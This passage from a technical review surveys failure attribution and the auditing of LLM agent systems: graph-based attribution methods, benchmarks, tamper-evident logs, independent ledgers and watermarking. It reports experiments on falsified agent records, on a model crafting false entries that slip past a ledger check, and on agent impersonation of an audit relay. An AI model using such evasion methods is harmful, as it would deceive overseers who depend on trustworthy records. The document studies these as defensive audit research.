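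CHIEF first turns the log into a hierarchical graph. The model divides the log into subtasks, guided by two worked solutions to similar tasks, and checks that the subtasks match what the agents did. Within each subtask, it summarizes each agent's behavior as an observation, a thought, an action and a result. It then adds edges between subtasks, between agents and between steps. Edges between steps record which data one step produced and another used. The other edges link a possible fault to its symptom, such as an invented fact in one agent's reasoning and an error in the next agent's result.

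Logs rarely record whether intermediate work succeeded, so the model writes a "virtual oracle" for each subtask. The oracle states the subtask's goal, its preconditions, the evidence to check and the criteria for success. CHIEF works backward from the last subtask, comparing each result with its oracle. If a subtask fails, CHIEF examines the agents involved in it, then the steps of any suspicious agent. This process produces a list of candidate errors.

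CHIEF then screens the candidates to separate causes from symptoms. For a suspicious step $x$, it looks for earlier faults that could explain the error:

$$
\mathcal{S}_{\text{cause}} = \{x' \in \text{Pre}(x) \mid \text{Bias}(x') \xrightarrow{\Phi} \text{Anomaly}(x)\}
$$

Here $\text{Pre}(x)$ is the set of steps before $x$, and $\Phi$ is the set of fault-and-symptom patterns on the edges. If no earlier step explains the error, CHIEF attributes it to $x$.

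In the recycling message log, no faulty step appears between the correction and the researcher's decision to release the figures. CHIEF would therefore probably return an empty $\mathcal{S}_{\text{cause}}$ and attribute the failure to the researcher instead of the harness's summary.

If an earlier step does explain the error, CHIEF checks whether the agents were stuck in a loop. In one example, a planner asked a web-browsing agent to find a 24-hour self-service printing location, and the browsing agent repeatedly ignored the self-service condition. The planner noticed the mistake and restated the condition, so CHIEF blamed the browsing agent. It would have blamed the planner if the planner had just repeated an instruction that had already failed. For errors that spread through data, CHIEF looks for the step that first turned a correct input into a wrong result. It also discards errors that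 the team later corrected.

Wang, Wu and colleagues call this screening counterfactual, because it concerns what would have happened if a step had gone differently. CHIEF never reruns the task to find out, so its verdict is an informed opinion about cause and effect. The same is true of a similar method by Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), who state in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that it relies on a model's assessment instead of a replay.

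### CHIEF's scores and what they isolate

The researchers tested CHIEF on Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs in which people had marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. Automatically generated teams produced 126 of the runs, and the hand-designed Magentic-One produced the other 58, which are generally longer. Agent accuracy is the share of runs for which a method names the right agent, and step accuracy is the share for which it names the exact step.

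One of the eight comparison methods is random guessing. Three others prompt a model. All-at-Once shows it the whole log, Step-by-Step has it judge each step in order, and Binary Search has it repeatedly narrow the range of steps. ECHO combines the verdicts of several simulated analysts. FAMAS reruns the task many times and compares the runs. AgenTracer and GraphTracer are models trained specifically for attribution. The scores below, in percent, are for methods that also receive the task's correct answer.

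| Method | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step | Generated teams: agent | Generated teams: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| All-at-Once | 50.0 | 5.2 | 61.1 | 13.5 |
| Step-by-Step | 36.0 | 6.6 | 39.7 | 27.4 |
| Binary Search | 51.7 | 6.9 | 44.1 | 24.0 |
| ECHO | 68.4 | 28.1 | 68.8 | 28.8 |
| FAMAS | 62.1 | 41.4 | 55.6 | 23.8 |
| AgenTracer | 69.1 | 20.7 | 69.6 | 42.9 |
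| GraphTracer | 74.9 | 28.6 | 76.6 | 50.0 |
| CHIEF | 77.6 | 29.3 | 76.8 | 52.0 |

CHIEF has the best score in every column except step accuracy on the Magentic-One runs, where FAMAS is well ahead. FAMAS gets extra evidence from reruns, which an outside auditor often can't do. It also used nearly eight times as many tokens as CHIEF on the Magentic-One runs. When CHIEF wasn't given the correct answer, its step accuracy stayed at 29.3% on the Magentic-One runs but fell to 45.6% on the generated teams.

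Every method started from the same logs, so better logging can't explain CHIEF's lead. Structure could explain it, but so could the methods' use of different models or CHIEF's access to worked solutions to similar tasks.

An experiment with parts of CHIEF removed gives a cleaner comparison. Given the graph without the oracles or the screening, the model found the right step in about 11 of the 58 Magentic-One runs, up from 3 with the plain log, but it named the right agent in 22, down from 29. Wang, Wu and colleagues suggest that the dense graph overloaded the model. For the generated teams, both scores improved, so adding a graph can help or hurt depending on the log and how the model uses it.

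### Adaptive Influence Graphs: the same model with more structure

In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) give the same model increasingly organized versions of each log, which better isolates the effect of structure.

The simplest way to add structure to a log is to join consecutive steps by the same agent into one block, which an ordinary program does without changing the text. To build an influence graph, a model then summarizes each block and records what the agent received, what it produced, and whether it wrote the output itself or passed it on. The model draws an edge between two blocks when the later one reused something from the earlier one in a way connected to the failure.

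In one run, a user asked about the cost of shipping a DVD to Colombia. The first agent's message changed the task to debugging a software error, and the last agent said the debugging had succeeded. In the influence graph, an edge labeled with the changed objective connected the first message directly to the last, several steps later.

For an adaptive influence graph, an agent that can search the log also decides where each block begins and ends. Another model checks the graph against the log and requests corrections for up to three rounds. A separate agent then investigates the failure by moving through the graph and opening log entries as needed.

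The following step accuracies, in percent, are for Who&When's generated teams, without the correct answer.

| What the model receives | Opus-5 | Sonnet-4 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw log | 46.4 | 20.6 | 19.8 |
| Log in blocks by agent | 48.8 | 48.4 | 45.2 |
| Influence graph | 52.0 | 49.6 | 51.2 |
| Adaptive graph, with tools to explore it | 55.2 | 54.0 | 53.2 |

For Sonnet-4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, most of the improvement comes from putting the log into blocks, which requires no inference about causes. Part of this improvement could be a formatting effect. In 76% of its wrong answers on the raw log, Sonnet-4 named the right agent but did not locate the mistake exactly.

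CHIEF looks less impressive beside these results. Using DeepSeek-V3.2 and without being given the correct answer, it found the right step in 45.6% of these runs, compared with 45.2% for blocks alone. It named the right agent more often, in 68.8% of runs compared with 62.7%. When Bakish and colleagues reran CHIEF with Opus-5, its step accuracy was 45.2%, slightly below the same model's accuracy with the raw log.

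Opus-5 gained less from structure than the other models. It gave 11 more correct answers in 125 runs with the full adaptive system than with the raw log, and neighboring rows in the table differ by only three or four runs. Elsewhere in the paper, Bakish and colleagues treat differences of up to four runs as sampling noise. The rows rank in the same order for all three models, which makes a real benefit more likely, but the size of each step is uncertain. On the Magentic-One runs, Opus-5 reached 29.3% step accuracy with the adaptive system, compared with 22.4% when it read the whole raw log at once.

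Later methods have raised the scores further. Liao and colleagues, who also look for loops that agents never escape, improved on the best earlier step accuracy in their comparison by 3.45 percentage points on the Magentic-One runs and 4.40 on the generated teams. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested their method on all 184 runs together and reached 52.7% step accuracy and 72.3% agent accuracy. The comparable figures for adaptive influence graphs with Opus-5, combining the two sets of results, are about 47% and 69%, although the two studies used different models.

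DeFA, which links each suspicious step to its sources and effects, also provides strong evidence that inferred links can help. When Deng and colleagues removed the links and their explanations from the last stage but kept the same steps and evidence, step accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2%.

Long logs remain difficult. On runs of 33 to 130 steps, DeFA found the exact step only 17.2% of the time, so an auditor who relied on it would usually look at the wrong step in the runs that take longest to read in full.

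### Errors introduced by reconstruction

A graph can also mislead an investigator about the cause. Wang, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that CHIEF's model may invent an edge and that the mistake can carry over into the diagnosis. *EDGE* (2026), which describes another graph-based attribution method, warns against treating such results as definitive and recommends human review.

Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *ASCon*, tested the effect of inferred edges. Their attribution model normally connects each step only to the next one. When they replaced these connections with dependencies that DeepSeek-V4-Pro inferred from the log, step accuracy fell by 6.30 percentage points on coding runs (about 8 of 127 runs) and 6.35 points on math runs (about 4 of 63). Agent accuracy on the coding runs rose by 3.15 points. Jiang and colleagues suggest that some inferred edges were wrong or too broad, which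 does more damage when the goal is to find an exact step.

These results seem to conflict with DeFA's, in which inferred links helped. One possible reason is that the language model in DeFA's last stage receives each link's explanation along with the text of the steps, so it can disregard a weak link. ASCon's much smaller model receives edges without explanations.

A correct edge can also fail to show where an error arose. In an example from *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026), a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the two birthplaces of US presidents that are farthest apart, but the next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy. An edge between the two steps accurately records where the information came from, but an investigator still has to compare the texts to see that the second agent introduced the error.

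In BLADE's tests, adding dependencies alone gave mixed results. Adding a judgment about how each agent used its source raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points in all four groups of runs examined. Guo and colleagues describe the dependencies as plausible relations, not verified causes.

Omissions can be just as harmful. DeFA's last stage can choose only from steps that earlier stages flagged or connected to the failure. In 16.8% of the Who&When runs, those steps did not include the one that human annotators had marked, so the last stage could not find it. BLADE avoids this problem by keeping every step in the log as a candidate, whatever the graph contains.

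Nobody yet knows how often reconstructed graphs are wrong. The benchmarks score the final verdict, and a method can identify the right step from a graph that contains false edges. Bakish and colleagues had no reference graphs to compare theirs with. Wu and colleagues have marked the 234 correct edges in ten traces by hand, but their full evaluation is still in progress. Kim and colleagues call for studies of whether LEDGER produces the same graph when it processes a session twice. If it doesn't, two auditors with identical logs could start from different graphs.

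### Checking the graph against the log

Supporters can reply that an auditor doesn't have to trust the graph, because each part of it can link to the original record. AgentTrails makes checking easier by labeling each edge with the basis for it. Some edges are exact matches, where a later tool call contains a file name or identifier that an earlier one returned. Others are candidates based on similar content, or edits proposed by a language model. An auditor can largely rely on the exact matches and spend time checking the rest.

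The agent that explores an adaptive influence graph has instructions to move blame along an edge only if the log confirms the problem. With Sonnet-4, it opened several log entries in 86.5% of runs and relied on the graph alone in 1.6%. Checking the log may contribute to the method's accuracy. Opus-5 found the right step in 50.4% of runs when it received the graph and log in a single prompt, and in 55.2% when it could explore the same graph and choose which entries to read. The comparison can't separate the benefit of checking from the benefit of a more flexible search.

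Source links are better at exposing false edges than missing ones. An auditor who opens the sources at both ends of a false edge may see that they are unrelated, but nothing prompts the auditor to look for a missing edge. Finding missing edges requires reading parts of the log that the graph doesn't point to, which uses up some of the time the graph was supposed to save.

Checking an edge against the log also fails if the log lacks the decisive fact. An auditor who traced the mistaken edge "researcher ignored correction" to the recycling team's message log would find two genuine messages that appear to confirm it.

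## The view that no record can be checked without a second writer

Coordinating through a structured record and organizing a message log afterwards both help an auditor read what the software wrote down, but neither helps much if the software left something out or wrote something false. The harness usually writes the only record, so an auditor has nothing to compare it with.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hearsay* that a record of this kind is only the harness's own account of the run. The title refers to the courtroom rule that a party can't prove its own conduct by describing it. In their view, a record counts as evidence only if someone who wasn't present can check it without trusting its writer. That requires an independent ledger of the run, written by something outside the harness. Better structure doesn't remove the problem, since the kernel is the only writer of PatchBoard's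 transaction log, for example, even though the log has precise fields and a full history.

### Gaps that nobody intended

A record can mislead without any dishonesty. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, accepts one tool call per turn. When the model sends several in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but it saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls were missing from the saved records, and 19 of the runs had at least one missing call. Most of the missing calls came from replies of this kind, and most of the others contained an argument that SWE-agent rejects. Someone reading one of those records would see an orderly series of steps and no sign of the missing calls.

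Dai and colleagues noticed the missing calls only because they had kept their own account of the runs. Of 365 unaltered records, 33 would mislead a reader. SWE-agent wrote 31 of these. The other four harnesses wrote 2 misleading records out of 281, so most harnesses kept fairly accurate records when nobody altered them. But an auditor couldn't have told the accurate records from the misleading ones by reading them.

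Attribution benchmarks can't reveal such gaps either. People labelled the decisive steps in Who&When by reading the logs, so a method could match every label and still miss a cause that was never logged.

Dai and colleagues also examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, mostly for coding, and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an audit log that the software only adds to, and one of these included a checksum that the same software computed. A language model made these judgments and had to quote a file and line for each one. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and found no framework that met the standard. Human annotators checked some of the audit's other findings, but not this one. The audit left out products whose source code isn't public, such as Claude Code.

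### What hash chains and signatures prove

The usual way to protect a log is a hash chain. Each entry contains the hash of the entry before it:

$$
e_i.\text{prev} = H(e_{i-1})
$$

If someone later edits entry 40, its hash no longer matches the value stored in entry 41. But a person who controls the whole log could recompute every hash from entry 40 onward, so someone else needs to hold a later hash from the original chain to detect the edit.

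Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, solve this by publishing hashes. Their recorder groups events into batches and computes a single hash, $M_t$, for each batch $t$. It then combines that hash with the value for the previous batch:

$$
R_t = H(M_t \parallel R_{t-1})
$$

The symbol $\parallel$ means joining two values end to end. The recorder puts $R_t$ on a public blockchain, where the operator can't change it. Anyone who receives an event from the log, with a short proof that it belongs to the batch, can check the event against the published $R_t$. In tests, the system detected every edit, deletion and reordering of past entries with no false alarms. It added about 48 microseconds per event, and publishing the hashes for 100,000 events cost $2.30.

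A company auditing itself may not need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain sufficient for internal audits if it is kept on storage that nobody can overwrite. If two organizations already agree on an auditor, a trusted timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler. The researchers recommend public chains for disputes in which the parties never agreed on a neutral third party.

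All these methods show that nobody has changed an entry since a certain time, but not that the entry was true when the software wrote it. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their system can't guarantee that entries written after someone has taken control of the machine are true, or that every event reaches the recorder. Wang and colleagues therefore treat how a record was created and its protection against later changes as separate attributes of a trace.

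Dai and colleagues gave the coding tool aider a hash chain and made the tool write false records. It left out one of the model's replies in 14 runs and added a sentence the model never wrote in another 14. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

A digital signature is a mark that only the holder of a secret key can make but anyone can verify. It ties a record to the key holder, who then can't easily disown it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that each organization sign the record of its own agents' actions, but notes that a signature proves only that the organization vouched for the record. *PCM* (2026) makes the same point about messages. If one agent asks another to refund $120 on an order, a signature confirms which agent sent the request, but not that the customer is owed the money. Because the sender's own claim is in doubt, PCM attaches to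 each message entries from a log that the sender can't write to.

Seals are still useful to an auditor who arrives months later, because they fix the account as it stood before any dispute. Structure is useful too. Bindschaedler and colleagues compared searches of their typed events with text searches of unstructured logs. In searches for delegations between agents, every typed result was relevant, compared with about one in 13 text results. In searches for decisions by safety checks, about one in 77 text results was relevant. The workloads were synthetic, but the results suggest that a structured record could save an auditor a great deal of time, even if its truth still depended on the harness.

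### What readers can establish from the record alone

To measure how much a reader can learn from a harness's record, Dai and colleagues ran five harnesses on fourteen coding tasks. Eight tasks recreated faults from production incidents, and six were software issues from SWE-bench. Each harness attempted each task twice with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, for 140 runs of at most seven minutes each. They repeated all 140 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and then ran three of the harnesses with GPT-5.5, which added 84 runs.

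Three models served as examiners. Each read one record at a time, along with two items the harness hadn't written: the failing test's output from before the run, and the changes to the code at the end. The examiner listed the agent's steps, named the fault, said whether the agent had fixed it, and judged whether someone had altered the record. It also quoted the passages behind its answers and labelled each corroborated or not. Thirty-three volunteers did parts of the same work.

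A program then located each quoted passage and determined its author. Any passage the agent hadn't written itself counted as corroboration. In one record, tool output confirming that a test file hadn't changed counted, but the agent's next message, reporting that all checks had passed, did not.

| Examiner | Fault named from final code only | Fault named with the record | Citations corroborated, by the program | Citations corroborated, by the examiner's own labels |
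|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17% | 91% | 69% | 87% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 74% | 41% | 96% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3% | 81% | 48% | 94% |

The record helps with diagnosis. Some of the improvement over the final code comes from the two outside items, since Claude named the fault in 64% of runs with those items and no record. Claude did just as well with the record but without those items. Five people who each read one record per task named the fault in 11 of 14 cases by majority vote, although only 41 of their 70 individual answers were correct.

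The exact percentages depend on who grades the answers. The table uses the majority verdict of three models, the strictest of which accepted only 72%, 49% and 59% of the answers given with the record. Human graders were also stricter than the majority, accepting 12 of a sample of 25 such answers, whereas the model majority accepted 18.

Examiners who could name the fault often had an incomplete picture of the run. The examiners typically recovered only 33% to 40% of the agent's main actions on the task's files, though they seldom invented any. That would be a serious shortcoming for an auditor who needs to know who decided what, but not for a developer looking for a bug.

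The examiners also overrated their evidence, by 18 percentage points for Claude, 55 for Gemini and 46 for DeepSeek. Before the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues predicted a gap of at least 10 points for Claude, and it was 30. These gaps appeared even under a lenient standard, which accepted tool output that only the harness had recorded. An auditor therefore shouldn't rely on these models to separate supported statements from the agent's own claims. People agreed with the program that identified authors on 82 of 100 sampled citations.

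### Whether readers notice a false record

For the question about alterations, Dai and colleagues made copies of 115 records and removed, changed or added one entry in each. They compared how often readers called the copies altered with how often readers called the originals altered.

| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Originals called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
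| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| People, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini's 85% detection rate is less impressive given its 42% false alarm rate. If one record in ten had been altered, fewer than one in five of the records Gemini flagged would be altered ones, compared with about half of those Claude flagged. But Claude would miss half of the altered records.

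These rates apply to fairly careful alterations. The researchers refined the altered copies until Claude could no longer pick them out significantly more often than chance when it saw both versions side by side. DeepSeek still did slightly better than chance. Cruder changes would probably be easier to notice, and a stronger model might notice these changes more easily.

Omissions are harder to detect, even for a better reader. DeepSeek detected 80% of the added entries but 22% of the removed ones. Dai and colleagues also asked Claude and DeepSeek whether aider's records were faithful to the run. Claude classified 7 of 14 records with a missing reply as unfaithful, but it also rejected 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek rejected 8 of 14 records with a missing reply and 11 of 14 honest ones. Neither model could tell an incomplete record from an honest one, and no reader could if nothing else in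 the record depends on the missing reply.

When asked directly, Claude recognized all 14 records with an added sentence as unfaithful. When asked only what had happened in the run, it quoted the added sentence every time as the agent's own report. An auditor who doesn't yet doubt the record is in much the same position as Claude in the second case.

### Keeping a ledger outside the harness

A harness has to call the model and act on files and programs, and Dai and colleagues recorded both from outside the harness. One program logged every request to the model and every reply, and other software logged each process that started and each file that changed. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the harness could reach the model only through the logging program and had no permission to write the outside loggers' entries in the ledger. The ledger has its own hash chain and a timestamp from a public service.

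A program then divides the harness's record into small units, such as one message, one tool call's arguments or one tool output, and compares them with the ledger. The harness left out any unit that appears only in the ledger, and added or changed any unit that appears only in the record. In the recycling example, the comparison could produce findings like these.

| Ledger | Harness's record | Finding |
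|---|---|---|
| Checker writes that the 48% comes from a draft | No such message | The record omits a message |
| No such message | Checker approves the 48% | The record contains a message that the checker never wrote |
| Checker reports 43% | Checker reports 48% | The record differs from what the checker wrote |

Each record format needs a rule of 15 to 26 lines for dividing it into units. Some also need exceptions for text that a harness is supposed to write itself, such as an error notice. The exceptions depend on the text's position in the record, not its wording, so copying a familiar phrase can't exempt text from the check.

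| Records | Altered records found | Unaltered records flagged for added or changed text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude runs, used to develop the rules | 98 of 115 | Not measured |
| DeepSeek runs, most rules fixed earlier | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| GPT-5.5 runs, three harnesses, all rules fixed in advance | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 runs, two more harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The third row is the best evidence, because Dai and colleagues published the rules in their repository before those records existed. The count of one false alarm in the DeepSeek runs is less reliable, because the researchers wrote some exceptions after seeing those records. With only the exceptions named beforehand, the program flagged 37 of the 115. In the last row, five of the 52 detections depend on a correction made to the scoring after the registered script failed to read one harness's database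 export.

Zero false alarms could also mean that the rules hardly ever fire. To test this, the researchers compared each of 199 unaltered records with the ledger of a different run, and the program flagged them all. Comparing the 84 GPT-5.5 records with their own ledgers also showed that SWE-agent had dropped tool calls from 15 of them. The table doesn't count these as false alarms, since the calls really were missing.

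Someone who knows the rules can get false entries past the check more easily. Dai and colleagues gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to add 100 false entries that the check would miss. The original check missed 35, all because of one gap. A one-line fix after the first 50 attempts closed the gap. The revised check caught all of the next 50, but it also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness.

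### Why readers gained so little from the ledger

Dai and colleagues also gave the examiners the ledger. On the Claude runs, the share of faults that each examiner named changed by about two percentage points or less. On the GPT-5.5 runs, the share that Claude named as an examiner fell by six points.

One reason is that these records were unaltered, so the ledger mostly repeated what the examiners already had. When Claude received an outside capture of the run instead of the harness's record, it named the fault in 86% of runs, close to its 91% with the record, so either account would do for diagnosis. A second account matters to an auditor mainly where it differs from the first, and the examiners' task didn't require them to look for differences.

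The examiners also tended to quote the agent's own words from the ledger. Those entries prove that the agent made a statement, but not that the statement was true. The share of Claude's citations that pointed to material from outside the harness rose by 12 points on its own runs, but the share that counted as corroborated rose by only 5 points. For Gemini and DeepSeek, the corroborated share fell slightly.

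A ledger can even mislead a reader. In another test, the researchers made a harness report failed tests as passed, both to the model and in its own record. The ledger captured the false result because it logged the traffic to the model. The agent fixed the fault anyway in 12 of 14 runs. In the other two, Claude correctly judged from the record that the fault remained, but with the ledger it concluded that the agent had fixed it. Two runs are too few to show how often this would happen. The outside software had also logged each test's exit code, which indicates whether a program succeeded. A mechanical comparison of those codes with the record exposed the false result in all 11 runs where it occurred and flagged none of 14 control runs.

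The mechanical comparison succeeds because its task is much narrower. It checks every unit for a counterpart, however unimportant the unit seems, and requires no understanding of the run. A reader following a repair has little reason to search thousands of lines for a missing message. However, Dai and colleagues never asked examiners who had the ledger to look for alterations. A model told to compare the two accounts line by line might do much better, so their results don't show that readers can't use a ledger.

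### What a second account leaves open

An auditor who relies on the ledger has to trust whoever runs it. An operator who controls both the agents and the ledger could rewrite both accounts so that they agree. The company that supplies the model may hold its own copy of the model calls. For the three harnesses in the main GPT-5.5 test, Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls, and every one matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers has no outside provider to ask, and a provider isn't neutral in a dispute about its own model.

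The check also doesn't cover the prompts that a harness writes, because no other party can confirm what they should have contained. The last tool output of a run never goes back to the model, so the ledger can't be used to confirm its text and has only the exit code of the process that produced it. Agreement between the accounts doesn't show that the agent was right. If the researcher in the recycling team misread a report, the ledger and the record would contain the same wrong figure.

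The overhead seems modest for short coding runs. The logging program added about a millisecond to each model call. The ledger needs to hold about 1.08 times as much data as the record, although the researchers' version stored 2.78 times as much because two of the harnesses kept rewriting their files. An organization would also have to protect a second copy of any sensitive information in the prompts.

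### From one agent to a team

Each run in *Hearsay* involved a single coding agent, so applying the results to a team takes some inference. If all the agents run in one harness, the argument about a single writer applies unchanged, because that harness writes the whole record. The comparison should apply in part. A message between agents appears in the model's reply to the sender and normally in the recipient's next request to the model, so a ledger of model traffic would capture both ends.

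For the recycling team, such a ledger would contain the request that the harness sent to the researcher at 10:14, including the summary that lacked the correction. An auditor could find the cause there even if the harness had kept only a message log. The automatic comparison wouldn't reveal it, because the harness did send that summary, so the auditor would have to read the request and notice that the correction was missing.

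A team's ledger also has to identify the agents, and if the harness supplies their names, the auditor is again relying on the harness. *Can the Audit Trail Be Trusted?* (Alaskar, 2026) shows what can go wrong even when the ledger has a separate writer. In clinical research, the study's setting, one agent might define a group of patients, another check dosing rules and a third review the result. Alaskar tested an existing system that isolates each agent and sends all messages through a relay, which also writes the audit ledger. The system had passed its own verification tests, and it blocked all 500 attempts to bypass the relay or break its routing rules.

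But the relay took the sender's identity from the content of the message. When a compromised agent posed as another agent, the ledger recorded the false sender, and the entry looked as authoritative as any other. Alaskar then tested a relay that identified each agent by its credentials. It blocked all 1,200 attempts in the study, including the impersonations, and logged each refused request under the credentials used to make it. The median delay was about half a millisecond per message. A second writer therefore helps only with facts it observes for itself, and the original relay did not observe who sent each message.

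*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) takes the same precaution by deriving an agent's authority from signed data outside the model, never from message text, though it assumes that the audit store is trustworthy. Each agent also needs its own key, because if several agents share one secret key, a valid mark shows only that one of them made it. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) simulates a healthcare reimbursement process in which the four participants have separate keys to establish their identities, while the components that create or check evidence of authorization share one secret.

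An auditor can know who sent each message and still not know who caused a failure. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has agents sign a trace as they pass a task along, and each recipient can check all the earlier signatures with almost no overhead. For some attacks, a model auditing the signed trace could still only narrow the blame to a group of agents. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) argues that tracing faults through a team requires knowing both who wrote each message and which tool output each decision relied on.

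Ordinary team logs often lack that second connection. *Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026) examined logs from the Agent Network Protocol, a standard for communication between agents. The logs recorded identity checks and whether a call succeeded, but they didn't connect a result to the agent that used it or to its effect on the task. After the researchers added these connections, audit scores on five types of risk ranged from 85.8% to 100%. A ledger of model traffic could show that a result reached an agent, but someone would still have to establish whether the agent used it.

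When agents belong to different organizations, a second writer may already exist. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), the organization that receives a request checks the sender's identity and records in its own log each action it allows. If the sending organization also keeps a log, an auditor can compare the two. Neither log covers what happened privately inside the other organization, and an action can be reliably traced to an organization only if nobody has stolen that organization's signing key.

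Dai and colleagues did not test teams or coordination records. A structured record might be easier to check than a free-form one, because an accepted edit should appear almost word for word in the reply of the agent that proposed it. A program could match each edit to that reply in the ledger and report any edit without a source. It could also find proposals that never reached the record, though the harness would have to log its rejections so that an auditor could tell them from omissions.

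## What an auditor must see to locate a failure

A message log can match an outside ledger word for word and still be hard to audit. The problem may be its form, since the log is long, mixes decisions with passing remarks and doesn't show how the steps connect. Or the log may omit facts the auditor needs, such as what an agent had read before it acted. Better organization, before or after the run, can fix the form but can't recover facts that were never recorded.

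Researchers can separate the explanations by varying how much of the same runs investigators see. The investigator is a language model in nearly all of these experiments, so the results apply most directly to automated audits.

### The final text alone

Sometimes an auditor has only the finished text, because someone copied it into an email or a report without the logs. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make the text carry evidence of which agents wrote it. Each agent has a secret key. While the agent writes, software makes some tokens slightly more likely and others slightly less likely, in a pattern that depends on the key. An auditor with a registry of the keys can test the text for each pattern.

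For the token at position $j$, the auditor computes a score $x_j(a)$ that measures how well the token fits agent $a$'s pattern. One token proves little, so the auditor averages the scores over a window of $w$ tokens that starts at position $t$:

$$
\text{average for agent } a = \frac{x_t(a) + x_{t+1}(a) + \dots + x_{t+w-1}(a)}{w}
$$

The agent with the highest average is the likely author of that stretch, and a lasting shift in its lead over the others suggests that another agent took over. In dialogues among four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. Two language models working from text without the signal scored no higher than 33%.

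Knowing who wrote a passage doesn't explain why it is wrong. In the recycling example, the writer produced the whole report, so the method would identify only the writer and show nothing about the checker, whose correction never reached the text.

Nian and colleagues also removed the agents' names from failed runs in the Who&When benchmark. A model that read each full transcript named the responsible agent in 54% of runs with the names present, 4% without them and 24% with names recovered from the signal. The method needs agents that cooperate in advance, and heavy rewriting weakens the signal. The researchers did not test the method against forgery.

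A final answer may not show what went wrong. *BTS-AgentBench* (2026) examined 216 failed runs and found a fault in the final answer of 93 (43.1%). Linked records, such as tool arguments and earlier phases of the work, added information about the failure in 202 (93.5%). Part of this gap comes from the grading rules, which include requirements for tool calls and intermediate steps that no final answer could show.

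### The agents' messages

A message log adds the agents' names, the order of their work and what they wrote along the way. Who&When, the benchmark used to test CHIEF, consists of such logs. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 184 failed runs from 127 agent teams. An error counts as decisive if correcting it would have made the run succeed. When a run has several such errors, the benchmark labels the earliest.

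Three experts spent about 84 hours on the labels. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own answers and settled those cases by discussion.

The researchers then had GPT-4o read the logs using three prompting methods, which later served as comparisons for CHIEF. The model either read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it reported a mistake, or searched it by repeated halving. The figures below average the results for generated teams and for Magentic-One, with and without the correct answer to the task.

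| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| All-at-once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step-by-step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The model identified the agent responsible for a failure most accurately when it could compare all the agents' behavior, but it was better at finding the step when it looked at one step at a time. Even then, its step accuracy was close to guessing. On logs of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the exact step.

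The errors partly canceled out over many runs. On the Magentic-One logs, all three methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. That result could help a developer decide which agent to improve, but it would not help an auditor investigate a single incident.

Newer models do better on the same logs. Deng and colleagues ran the step-by-step method with three models and found the exact step in 22.3% to 27.2% of all 184 runs. GPT-4o's results work out to about 13% without the correct answer and 20% with it. Opus-5 did better still with the raw logs in Bakish and colleagues' tests. Accuracy rose without any change to the form or contents of the logs, so part of the original difficulty lay with the models that read them.

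### Which step counts as decisive

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* presents TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs with full execution traces. It defines the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. Let $\mathcal{T}_{\leq t}$ be the run up to step $t$, $\mathcal{C}(\mathcal{T}_{\leq t})$ the set of possible continuations, and $\Omega$ the outcome, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. Then

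$$
t^* = \min\{t : \Omega(\mathcal{T}_{\leq t} \oplus \mathcal{T}') = 0 \text{ for every } \mathcal{T}' \in \mathcal{C}(\mathcal{T}_{\leq t})\}
$$

where $\oplus$ joins the first part of the run to a continuation. The responsible agent is the one that acted at $t^*$.

Few steps would meet this definition if it were taken literally, because a later agent might always happen to notice the mistake. The annotators therefore have to consider the agents' roles. If one agent invents a fact and another is supposed to check it, the run is recoverable until the second agent misses the error, so the decisive step is the failed check.

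The two benchmarks would probably label the recycling run differently. Under Who&When's definition, the decisive error is the researcher's message of 10:02, because a correct figure there would have led to a correct report. Under TraceElephant's, it is the release at 10:14, because the team could still recover at 10:02, when a checker was about to examine the figure. An auditor using either definition would blame the researcher and could not assign any blame to the harness that shortened the researcher's history.

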